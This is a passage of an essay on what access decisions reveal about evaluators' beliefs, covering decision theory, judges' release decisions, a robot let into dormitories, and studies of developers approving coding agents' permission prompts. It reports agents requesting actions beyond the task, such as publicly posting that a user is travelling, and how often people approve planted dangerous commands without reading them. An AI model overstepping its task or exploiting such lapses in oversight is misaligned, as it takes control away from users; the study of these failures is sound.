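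In the access example, one absurd explanation is that the evaluator wants to make exactly the decisions in the log and always succeeds. Another is that she wants the opposite and always fails. Both take little more to describe than the decisions themselves. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which decisions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably makes it more complex. Their proof holds only up to a fixed program length, which depends on the programming language. It shows that simplicity alone doesn't guarantee finding the reasonable explanation, but not that this explanation is always more complex.

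Their result is about wants and rationality, but a preference for simple beliefs would go wrong in a similar way. Baccelli notes that if an evaluator maximises expected utility and rules nothing out, her choices also fit a description in which she considers every state equally likely. Few beliefs are simpler than a credence of 0.5 about every agent, but her utilities would then have to change from one agent to the next to account for her decisions.

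### What choices leave out

Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs information beyond choices, at least when the person has no influence over the event. He illustrates this with a method devised by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. The observer asks Mr Smith to compare outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", and lotteries over such outcomes with stated chances. Because the chances are stated, his answers don't depend on how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. They show what money is worth to him in each state, and the observer can divide those values out of his bets to find his beliefs.

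The same division would distinguish Anna from Ruth, whose choices reveal only the products of credence and utility, 9.2 and −7.2. If a woman's answers show that her utilities are in the ratio 10 to −90, dividing gives credences of 0.92 and 0.08. If the ratio is 18.4 to −14.4, it gives 0.5 and 0.5.

But Mr Smith can never choose between an operation that has succeeded and one that has failed, so no decision could confirm his answers. No decision could confirm the usual assumption that $50 is worth the same to him in both states either, because it means he is indifferent between "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies".

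An observer of access decisions might try to estimate the evaluator's threshold from real choices alone. He could tell her that 85 out of every 100 agents from one supplier are safe, and 75 out of every 100 from another. If she admits an agent from the first supplier and refuses one from the second, her threshold appears to lie between 0.75 and 0.85, and he can use that range to interpret her decisions about other agents. This check is sensible, but it works only if she adopts the stated proportions as her credences. If she privately discounts them, her threshold is lower than he thinks, and he can't tell from these choices alone.

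### When granting access changes what the agent does

In the cases so far, the evaluator's decision has not affected whether the agent is safe. Decision theorists call it act-dependence when the probability of a state depends on what the person does. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who will receive $100 if he misses a target. He can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is poor evidence of how good he thinks his aim is.

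An agent that behaves well in a sealed test environment may behave differently on a real network. Suppose the evaluator's credence that it will behave safely is 0.97 if she refuses access and 0.85 if she grants it. Granting has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so she refuses. An observer can infer that her credence in safe behaviour after a grant is at most 0.9, but he would be wrong to infer that she doubts the agent's behaviour in its present environment. Refusing is worth 0 to her whatever the agent does, so any other number in place of 0.97 would fit her decision equally well. Baccelli (2018), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, describes act-dependence as a further source of infinitely many representations of the same preferences, in addition to state-dependence.

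The effect can also make an agent look more trusted than it is. An evaluator may think an agent would behave safely only 80 per cent of the time if left alone, but still admit it because she plans to watch it closely and expects this to raise the figure to 95 per cent.

Oddly, act-dependence can sometimes help the observer. Suppose she can admit the agent with or without a supervisor, and her credence in safe behaviour is 0.95 with one and 0.85 without. A rival description would have to divide her credences in safe behaviour by some number a and her credences in unsafe behaviour by some number b, with the same a and b for both options. Since credences must add up to 1,

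0.95/a + 0.05/b = 1 and 0.85/a + 0.15/b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no rival description exists. Baccelli (2019) proves a general version, which requires as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He assumes that the evaluator's utilities depend on the state but not on the act, and that no way of influencing events is more burdensome to her than another. Supervision usually takes effort, so the second assumption will often fail for access decisions.

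Baccelli also shows that this argument works even if the person influences nothing, as long as her probabilities vary from one option to another. For example, her credence that the agent is safe might range from 0.85 to 0.95, and she might judge each option by whichever figure makes it look worst. She would then use 0.85 when considering whether to admit the agent and 0.95 when considering a bet that it is unsafe. This partly revises Baccelli's earlier view that the problem affects all theories of choice alike. He still finds it unsolvable from choices for people who maximise expected utility with a single credence. Even for others, the inference is complicated because the range may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a belief.

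### Belief identification by proxy

Tsakas offers a way to measure a belief when the person cares which state is true. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, she gives him a 0.90 chance of recovery. But she loves him and may value money much more if he is well.

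The solution is to ask her about something else, which Tsakas calls a proxy. Her husband has entered a trial of a new drug without knowing it. She knows that he had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. The observer asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he remains paralysed. She answers 0.80 and 0.40.

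The observer can reward the wife's accuracy on each question separately, paying for the first answer only if her husband recovers and for the second only if he doesn't. Given either outcome, she has no reason to care whether he had the drug, so money is worth the same to her whichever group he was in. Her different feelings about recovery and paralysis therefore no longer distort her answers.

Let x be her probability that he will recover, given that he may have had the drug. Her two answers must average out to the known chance of 0.50:

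0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, so x = 0.25.

This determines her probability for each combination.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo would leave his chances as they were before the trial, so her original credence in his recovery is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The insurance choice had suggested 0.90, but her indifference about the policy implies that figure only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. Her indifference is consistent with a credence of 0.10 if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well.

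The method replaces one assumption with four that may be easier to defend:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This would fail if the drug had serious side effects.
- There is some result, here the placebo, that leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the announced 50 per cent.
- She thinks the drug makes a difference. If her two answers were equal, every value of x would fit or none would.

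Her answers can confirm the last assumption if the first is true, but choices cannot verify any of the other three. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher also moves an assumption to where it is more plausible. If one proxy seems doubtful, the observer can try another, such as a gene linked to recovery or a forecast that may have come from an expert or a charlatan.

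The forecast could be adapted to access decisions. Suppose the evaluator sees a report that the agent is safe, and learns that the report is equally likely to have come from an expert or a coin toss. She says that the probability of an expert source is 0.55 if the agent is safe and 0.25 if it is unsafe. If x is her credence that the agent is safe after seeing the report, then 0.55x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.50, so x is 0.833. The probability that the agent is safe and the report came from the coin is 0.833 × 0.45 = 0.375. Dividing this by 0.50, the probability that the report came from the coin, gives her credence without the report, 0.75.

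Here the method is very sensitive to small errors. If she had said 0.52 instead of 0.55, the result would have been 0.89. Questions of the form "if the agent is unsafe, how likely is it that..." are also hard to answer, and Tsakas acknowledges that such reasoning can cause difficulties in practice. The observer can also pay her only once it is known whether the agent is safe, which is an obstacle with AI agents because one that has done no harm so far may still be unsafe.

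### Attitude to risk

An observer who is wrong about a bettor's attitude to risk can misread the bet, even when nobody cares which state is true. *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) measured how much difference this makes in an experiment with 111 people at the University of Durham.

The experimenters had a white box and a blue box, each containing the same number of ten-sided dice. Dice in the white box had six white sides and four blue ones, and dice in the blue box had four white sides and six blue ones. The experimenters picked a box at random without revealing which, rolled its dice, and announced how many had landed on each colour. If four out of five dice came up white, for example, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.77 that the box was white. The participants then bet £3 with each of 19 bookmakers, who offered different odds on the two boxes.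 The odds at which a participant switched from betting on white to betting on blue were the evidence of her belief. Each participant played 30 rounds, and the experimenters paid out on one of her bets, chosen at random.

Antoniou and colleagues used a separate task, in which participants chose between 20 pairs of lotteries with known chances, to estimate how much the participants disliked risk. They then estimated the participants' beliefs twice, once assuming risk neutrality and once allowing for the measured risk aversion. Under risk neutrality, the estimated beliefs matched Bayes' rule exactly when the correct answer was 0.6 and came fairly close when it was 0.77 or 0.88. With risk aversion included, the estimates fell well short of the correct answers, especially at the higher probabilities.

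For example, a bookmaker whose odds imply a 0.70 chance of white returns £4.29 for £3 on white and £10 for £3 on blue. Someone with a credence of 0.65 in white who wants the most money on average will bet on blue, since 0.35 × 10 is more than 0.65 × 4.29. If her utility is the square root of the payout, which is close to the average attitude in the experiment, she will bet on white, because 0.65 × √4.29 is more than 0.35 × √10. She will keep betting on white until the odds imply a chance of about 0.78. An observer who assumes she is risk-neutral will take her to be a good Bayesian with a credence of 0.78, when her credence is 0.65 and she has underweighted the evidence.

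The model with risk aversion clearly fit the data better. Allowing for people to overweight or underweight probabilities didn't bring the estimated beliefs back into line with Bayes' rule. Antoniou and colleagues leave open a different explanation, that people are more cautious about a probability they have to work out than about one they are told. If so, the lottery choices understate people's caution in the betting task, and we can't be sure what they believe even in an experiment with dice.

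An observer of access decisions has less information. Even if he knows that a safe agent will earn the evaluator's team $10,000 and an unsafe one will cost it $90,000, he can't calculate a threshold without knowing how she feels about risking a large loss.

### Detecting mistaken beliefs in judges' decisions

An observer may be able to compare an evaluator's beliefs about two agents even if he can't measure either belief. Suppose her utilities are the same for both agents. If she would risk three times as much damage with one agent as with the other for the same gain, her odds that the first is safe are three times as high, because the unknown multipliers cancel out.

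In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) compares cases to study the pretrial release decisions of New York City judges from 2008 to 2013. A judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial without knowing whether that person will return to court. Like the evaluator, the judge can make two kinds of mistakes, releasing someone who won't appear or detaining someone who would have.

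For each judge, the records show how often the judge released defendants with given characteristics, such as race, age, current charge and criminal record, and how many of those released then failed to appear. Nobody can observe whether the detained defendants would have appeared. But the courts assign judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of people whom only the lenient judges release therefore narrows the range of what could have happened if the strict judges had released more people.

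Rambachan's key assumption restricts the judge's preferences. He allows some characteristics, such as race, to affect how much a judge minds each kind of mistake, but assumes that others, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only the judge's beliefs about what the defendant will do. He doesn't need to know how bad the judge considers each mistake. He also allows the judge to have private information, such as an impression formed in the courtroom.

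Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, 40 per cent of those with many missed court dates fail to appear after a judge releases them, and at most 25 per cent of those with clean records whom the judge detains would have failed to appear. The judge could have reduced missed appearances without detaining more people by releasing fewer defendants with many missed court dates and more with clean records. Under the restriction, no trade-off between the two kinds of mistake can justify these decisions if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

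Rambachan looks for such misrankings and estimates that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. These judges' beliefs differed too little between defendants at predictably low and predictably high risk. The true share may be higher, because the test can detect only mistakes that no permitted preferences could explain.

Without the restriction on preferences, the mistakes can't be detected. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic can affect the judge's utilities, and the judge might have had useful private information, then any pattern of releases is consistent with accurate beliefs under some set of utilities. The judge in the example might be much more averse to detaining people with long records. The limits on what the detained defendants would have done are just as necessary, because without them one could always say that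 the judge had private information that predicted each defendant's behaviour perfectly.

A critic could argue that the judges Rambachan identifies had accurate beliefs but cared about something his restriction excludes. A judge might consider detention worse for someone who has never been to jail. Rambachan tries several versions of the restriction and reaches the same conclusion with each. But he tests the restriction and the accuracy of the beliefs together, so a critic can always defend the beliefs by rejecting the restriction.

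A company could run a similar test on its evaluators if it assigned access requests to them at random. It might assume that the system an agent wants to use affects an evaluator's stakes, while the agent's test record affects only her beliefs. If 8 per cent of the poorly tested agents she admits to a system go on to misuse it, and at most 3 per cent of the well-tested agents she refuses would have done so, she is probably paying too little attention to the test records. The company would learn that her beliefs were wrong in this respect, but not her credence about any one agent.

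### Is it necessary to separate belief from utility?

An observer who only wants to predict the evaluator's choices can use the products of her credences and utilities without separating the two. For full access, the products 9.2 and −7.2 are enough to predict both Anna's choices and Ruth's. Tsakas makes the same point about the wife, since every description that fits her preferences yields the same predictions about her insurance.

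Abram Demski's 2018 essay *Policy Approval* applied a related idea to AI systems that act on a person's behalf. One common proposal is that such a system should learn what the person values and then pursue it using its own beliefs. Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this system might do things the person would reject, because she doesn't share its beliefs. He suggested that it should instead choose the policy she would rate highest by her own beliefs and values together. To do this, the system needs to know how she ranks policies, and Anna and Ruth rank them in the same way.

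This works as long as nobody has to replace her beliefs with better ones. Suppose an AI assistant handles access requests for the evaluator and has good evidence that an agent is safe with probability 0.7. If she has Anna's utilities, granting full access has an expected utility of 7 − 27 = −20, so the assistant should refuse. If she has Ruth's, it is 12.9 − 4.3 = 8.6, so the assistant should grant access. The assistant can't tell from her past choices which utilities she has. An assistant that follows Demski's rule avoids this problem by relying on her credence, and would grant access in both cases. That is a bad decision for Anna, though she would have made it herself.

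Prediction fails for the same reason. If the observer convinces the evaluator that exactly 70 per cent of agents like this one are safe, Anna will now refuse full access because the figure is lower than she believed, while Ruth will grant it because the figure is higher than she believed.

Rambachan's work on judges suggests how much the distinction can matter. He estimated the effect of letting an algorithm decide in place of the judges who made systematic mistakes. When it replaced only their decisions about defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, social welfare by his measure was never lower than under the judges and was up to 20 per cent higher. When it replaced all their decisions, welfare could be up to 25 per cent lower, depending on how he weighted missed court appearances against detention.

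## Do people who grant access believe the agent is safe?

An observer who infers a belief from a decision to grant access assumes that the evaluator considered how likely the agent was to be safe. Researchers have studied how people respond when a machine asks for access, first at student dormitories and more recently on software developers' computers. Many people granted it for reasons that had little to do with safety, and some helped a robot into their building even though they said it might be a bomb.

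### A robot at the dormitory door

In March 2016, researchers at Harvard placed a small wheeled robot outside two dormitories whose doors open only with a card. When somebody came near, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its replies. The robot could not open the door, so it got in only if someone held the door or pressed the wheelchair-access button.

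Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Piggybacking Robots* that residents had good reasons to refuse access. Signs at the entrances told them not to let others follow them in, an email had warned all students about thieves less than a week earlier, and Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years.

The study covered 108 people in 72 trials, each with one person or one group. In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In others it asked to enter while disguised as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub, with a box of cookies on top.

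| What the robot did | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Only one of the 108 people asked the robot whether it had card access, according to *In automaton we trust*, an article by Harvard's engineering school. The robot repeated its request instead of answering, and the group let it in.

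Booth and colleagues define "overtrust" as believing that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. They count every entry as overtrust, which assumes that people help a robot in only if they believe it is harmless. Their own interviews give some reason to doubt that assumption.

### People who mentioned a bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone said that the robot might be a bomb, either at the door or in the interview afterwards. They helped it anyway in 13 of those 15 trials, compared with 29 of the other 57. People who mentioned a bomb therefore often helped the robot, but the study doesn't show that people who think of a bomb are more likely to help, because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

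Booth and colleagues count remarks from the interview together with remarks at the door, so some of these people may have thought of a bomb only when a researcher asked about their concerns. The count therefore doesn't show that they believed the robot was dangerous when they let it in.

The questions may also have affected the comparison. According to the paper's description of its method, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked people who had refused why. A student who briefly thought of a bomb but walked on because she was late might have mentioned only that she was late. Elsewhere the paper quotes the two questions together, as if everyone had heard both, so it is hard to know how much the difference in questions mattered.

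In 18 trials the participants declined to be interviewed, so they could have mentioned a bomb only at the door. If none of them did, and all 18 refused to help, then 29 of the 39 people who gave an interview and didn't mention a bomb helped. That is 74 per cent, which is much closer to the 87 per cent among those who did mention one.

Someone who thought of a bomb before opening the door may still have considered it extremely unlikely. Suppose that letting in a bomb would be 100,000 times as bad for her as the awkwardness of turning the robot away. She should help if her credence that it is a bomb is below about 1 in 100,000. If her credence were one in a million, helping would be the better choice, and she could still honestly say that she had wondered about a bomb. Two earlier bomb scares that Booth and colleagues cite were false alarms, which might have made such a low credence seem reasonable.

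If her credence was instead 1 in 1,000, she expected to lose about 100 by helping, and we need another explanation for her decision. Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since a dormitory has security guards and staff, but add that no participant gave this reason. Nobody asked the participants for a probability, so we can't tell which of them helped because they thought the danger was remote.

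### Company, courtesy and curiosity

Groups let the undisguised robot in 71 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for people on their own (p = 0.024). The robot looked the same and said the same words to both. If the decisions depended only on beliefs about safety, being in a group would have to make people much more confident that an unfamiliar robot was safe.

Part of the difference could arise without any change in belief, because a group lets the robot in if any one member opens the door. If each member did so independently 3 times in 16, like the people who came alone, a pair would let the robot in 34 per cent of the time. For the mix of groups in the whole study, which had two to five people each, the figure would be about 39 per cent. That is still well below 71 per cent, though all these figures are rough because there were so few trials.

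Shared responsibility may explain some of the rest. Suppose a student would gain 10 from letting in a safe robot and lose 90 from letting in a dangerous one, but would lose only 30 if she shared the blame with two friends. The minimum credence in the robot's safety that she needs to let it in falls from 0.9 to 0.75 when her friends are there. With a credence of 0.8, she would let the robot in with her friends but not alone.

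Booth and colleagues also suggest that people in groups felt reassured by the presence of others. If so, being in a group did change their beliefs. A friend's calm is some evidence that there is nothing to fear, but weak evidence if the friend is calm only because everyone else is.

The cookie disguise raised the proportion of lone people who helped from 19 to 76 per cent (p = 0.001). Belief probably played a part, since almost everyone the researchers asked about the disguised robot thought it was delivering cookies. But a delivery also makes helping more worthwhile, because somebody inside is waiting for food, and makes refusing more awkward, so we can't tell from the decisions how much of the increase came from belief.

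*Social exposure examining the underlying insecurities in the future of robotics*, from the security company Kaspersky, describes a similar test at a secure entrance in Ghent, Belgium. About 40 per cent of staff let the robot in when it asked to follow them. When it carried a pizza box, staff seemed less inclined to question why it was there.

The Harvard interviews provide some direct evidence that trust mattered. People rated their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5, and those with higher ratings were more likely to have helped (r = 0.38, p = 0.005), a correlation that accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in who helped. But the question was about autonomous systems in general, and it came after the decision, so someone who had just held a door for a robot might have wanted her answer to match what she had done. General trust also can't explain the effect of the cookies.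 People who were alone gave nearly the same average rating whether the plain robot (3.10) or the disguised one (3.06) asked to enter, yet they were four times as likely to help the disguised robot.

Courtesy is another possible reason. Booth and colleagues argue that if people respond to robots as they do to other people, they may find it rude to keep one out and help it despite knowing the risk. People have a strong habit of holding doors for each other. The researchers cite an official report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

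Others were curious. One woman admitted that she had let the cookie robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Her decision suggests that she didn't expect a disaster, but an observer who assumed she was weighing a useful delivery against a security risk would be wrong about her utilities.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. A robot leaving a building is much less of a threat than one entering it, so if fear were the main reason for refusing, nearly everyone should have let the robot out. Only 4 of 10 lone people did, which is not significantly different from the 3 of 16 who let it in (p = 0.181). Some participants said they saw no harm in leaving the robot where it was, and many didn't know what it was for. Refusals also included everyone who walked past, most of whom may have given the robot little thought, and a clearly alarmed student who ran to fetch the security guard.

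### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many coding agents ask the developer for permission before taking certain actions. Each request calls for a small decision about access, and a developer may make hundreds of these decisions in a day.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that developers trust the agent or that they have stopped paying attention.

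The approval rate alone supports neither conclusion, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and two developers each approve 97 per cent of requests. One reads everything and refuses the 10 dangerous requests and another 20 that she considers unnecessary. The other reads almost nothing and refuses one dangerous request and 29 others that came at a bad moment.

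The figure also leaves out requests that never reached a person because the user had allowed them in advance. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests that people don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than permission requests.

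### Planting dangerous requests

A better way to test whether people evaluate requests is to include some they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

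The result is more informative than the 97 per cent because the harmlessness of the request cannot explain these approvals. A tester who approved the command either didn't read it, didn't understand it, or didn't mind. The last is a serious possibility because the testers knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it measured, and the code was not their own. If a tester thought approval would gain her 10 by letting her finish sooner, and a disaster in a practice environment would lose her only 1, her threshold credence was about 0.09, so she might have recognised the danger and approved anyway.

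Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and the study compared the testers with that product's automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was more cautious in its earlier article, where it conceded that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

Independent researchers have found that people refuse more often, but still approve many harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 requests for these excessive actions (40 per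 cent), and 94 per cent of the actions that the task required.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 volunteers and made half of the agent's requests unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the harmless ones. This difference shows that their approvals depended partly on what the agent was asking to do.

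scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players made some 409,000 decisions in total. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, and 7 per cent of players approved everything. The game was not an academic study, and the players knew they were looking for threats.

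| Who decided | Requests they should have refused | Proportion refused |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers using Claude Code | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% of requests | About 66% |
| Supervisors of the simulated day | 39% of requests | 60% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% of requests | 45% |

People refused far more of the dangerous requests when such requests were common. This would make sense if people look harder when they expect danger, but the studies also used different people, tasks and requests, so they don't isolate the effect of expectations. Ordinary work is closest to the first row in that dangerous requests are rare, but a developer has more reason to protect her own files than a tester has to protect a practice environment.

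Approving a request that goes beyond the task doesn't always indicate a mistaken belief, because a person may know she didn't ask for the action and still welcome it. In Yan's study, the agent asked to call the airport to confirm a flight and to post publicly that the user was travelling, neither of which was part of the task. Among participants who decided on every action, 88 per cent allowed the call, but only 21 per cent allowed the post.

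Asking for control also doesn't necessarily indicate distrust. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, and in 81 per cent of cases they chose to have the agent ask them each time. They then approved 67 per cent of the excessive requests that reached them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 per cent above, because the participants' own rules determined which requests they saw. But an observer who took "ask me first" as a sign of distrust would have predicted more refusals.

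### What the prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that an approval prompt may describe a command without explaining what it will do to the user's files. Even an evaluator who reads the whole prompt may then have to rely on her general opinion of the agent when deciding whether to approve the command.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the information in the prompt matters by giving each group of 20 volunteers a different version.

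| What the prompt included | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same information, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The groups were small, and the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Still, the volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see how the action related to their instructions. Someone who approves a file transfer after seeing only a short description may sincerely believe it is harmless, even though she would refuse it if she knew where the file's contents came from. Her approval is evidence of her credence given that description, and an observer who has the full log should not assume that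 she took the log into account.

### Approving without reading

Reading a request is a kind of test. If a harmful approval is 90 times as bad as having to run the test, as in the earlier example, a developer should approve a request without reading it when her credence that it is harmless is above 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989.

Suppose also that she starts out thinking every proportion of harmful requests from the agent, from none to all, is equally likely. After n harmless requests in a row, the probability that the next one is harmful is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After 88 harmless requests it is 1/90, and from then on she does better by not reading.

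Her 89th approval would show that she is at least 98.9 per cent sure that a typical request from the agent is safe, but not what she thinks of the command on her screen, because she hasn't looked at it. If the command would erase her work, a glance at it might lower her confidence that it is safe from 99 per cent to almost zero. Someone reading a log that lists the command next to her approval could easily assume that she judged that command to be safe.

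This could explain part of a decline in refusals that Anthropic found among its testers, since a long run of harmless requests is a good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

Fatigue would produce the same decline if testers became too tired to read but still thought a dangerous request was just as likely as before. The figures also compare different testers, because each saw only one planted command. People who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the beginning.

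Developers' accounts suggest that both habit and belief play a part in granting access. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

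Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to inferring beliefs from approvals, because approvals given by habit are not separate judgements.

Yet people still seem to use some judgement. In the same survey, 77 per cent said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer may glance at a prompt just long enough to decide whether it needs reading. In that case, her approval of a routine-looking request depends only on her belief that it looks routine.

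People may also approve access for a reason unrelated to trust in the agent. About 82 per cent of survey respondents were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. For example, if isolation reduces the loss from 90 to 5, and the gain is still 10, the threshold credence falls from 0.9 to 0.33. An observer who doesn't know that the agent is isolated will greatly overestimate the confidence needed for approval.

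### Knowing about the danger

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who knew about security problems with agents were less careful about approving actions. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. If developers approved requests because they believed agents were safe, those who knew about problems should have been more careful.

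The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long each developer had used agents. This control matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey can't show what causes the difference, but developers who know of incidents may also know how rare they are among all the requests that agents make. They could then take the danger seriously and still think the next request is almost certainly harmless.

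Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an observer can't assume that a developer who is thorough in other work also evaluated a request. The type of action made some difference. About 21 per cent often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36 per cent did so for access to the internet or to outside services.

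These are self-reports, and people may be wrong about how closely they check an AI's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Several had realised only afterwards that they had stopped evaluating the AI's work. One said that an AI system's reference to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed in an obvious way, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the obvious failures but often missed the hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some of them had done only general checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it.

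These participants accepted code they believed was correct, unlike a tester who knowingly approves a dangerous command because the environment isn't real. An observer who inferred from their acceptance that they were confident would have been right. The observer would have been mistaken only in relying on that confidence to decide whether the code was safe to use.

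## What does a person report when asked to think it over?

If an observer can't tell from an evaluator's decision what she believes, he can ask her. She can answer without working out her utilities, and he doesn't have to guess them. But people usually answer a question about what they believe by thinking about the topic, so asking may lead her to form a belief she didn't hold when she made the decision.

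### Looking at the agent

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans considered how he would answer if someone asked whether he thought there was going to be a third world war. He says he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if he were asked whether there will be one (quoted in the review essay *Eyes Directed Outward*, 2020). He would think about governments and weapons, for example, not search his mind for a belief. Similarly, an evaluator asked "Do you believe the agent is safe?" will probably think about the agent's test results and behaviour so far.

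Philosophers call this "transparency" because a person looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes transparency accounts as some of the more promising explanations of how people know their own minds.

Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). *Knowing What You Believe* quotes him as writing elsewhere that someone can answer the question of whether she believes P "by consideration of the reasons in favour of P itself". He contrasted two ways of inquiring into one's own mind. In a theoretical inquiry, a person studies herself as an observer would. An evaluator might read her access log, notice that she has approved every request from the agent, and conclude that she seems to trust it. In a deliberative inquiry, she asks what to believe, and the inquiry ends when she makes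 up her mind. Moran thought that people normally deliberate. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his argument that nobody could rely on theoretical inquiry alone, because a person who treated all her thoughts as mere data about herself would have no beliefs left to study.

An evaluator who concludes that the agent is safe still has to get from that conclusion to a claim about what she believes. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Alex Byrne suggests that she does this by following a rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. Her report of her belief can be correct even if she is wrong about the agent, because she can't apply the rule without first concluding that the agent is safe.

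A "yes" may still be ambiguous. In *Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who says "yes" to the question about a third world war has reached a judgement about the world or about himself. If the evaluator means only that the agent is safe, she may not have considered how sure she is. An observer who wants her credence should ask for a probability. She will probably reach that figure, too, by weighing the evidence about the agent.

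### A new belief or an old one

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent full access only if her credence that it is safe is at least 0.9. On Tuesday, after a few seconds' thought, her credence is 0.93, so she grants access. On Thursday, an observer asks her how likely the agent is to be safe. While considering the question, she remembers an odd entry in the agent's log, which is three times as likely to come from an unsafe agent as from a safe one. Her odds that the agent is safe fall from 93:7 to 31:7, so she reports a credence of 0.82. If the observer takes this as a report of what she believed on Tuesday, the observer will wrongly conclude that she acted against her own belief.

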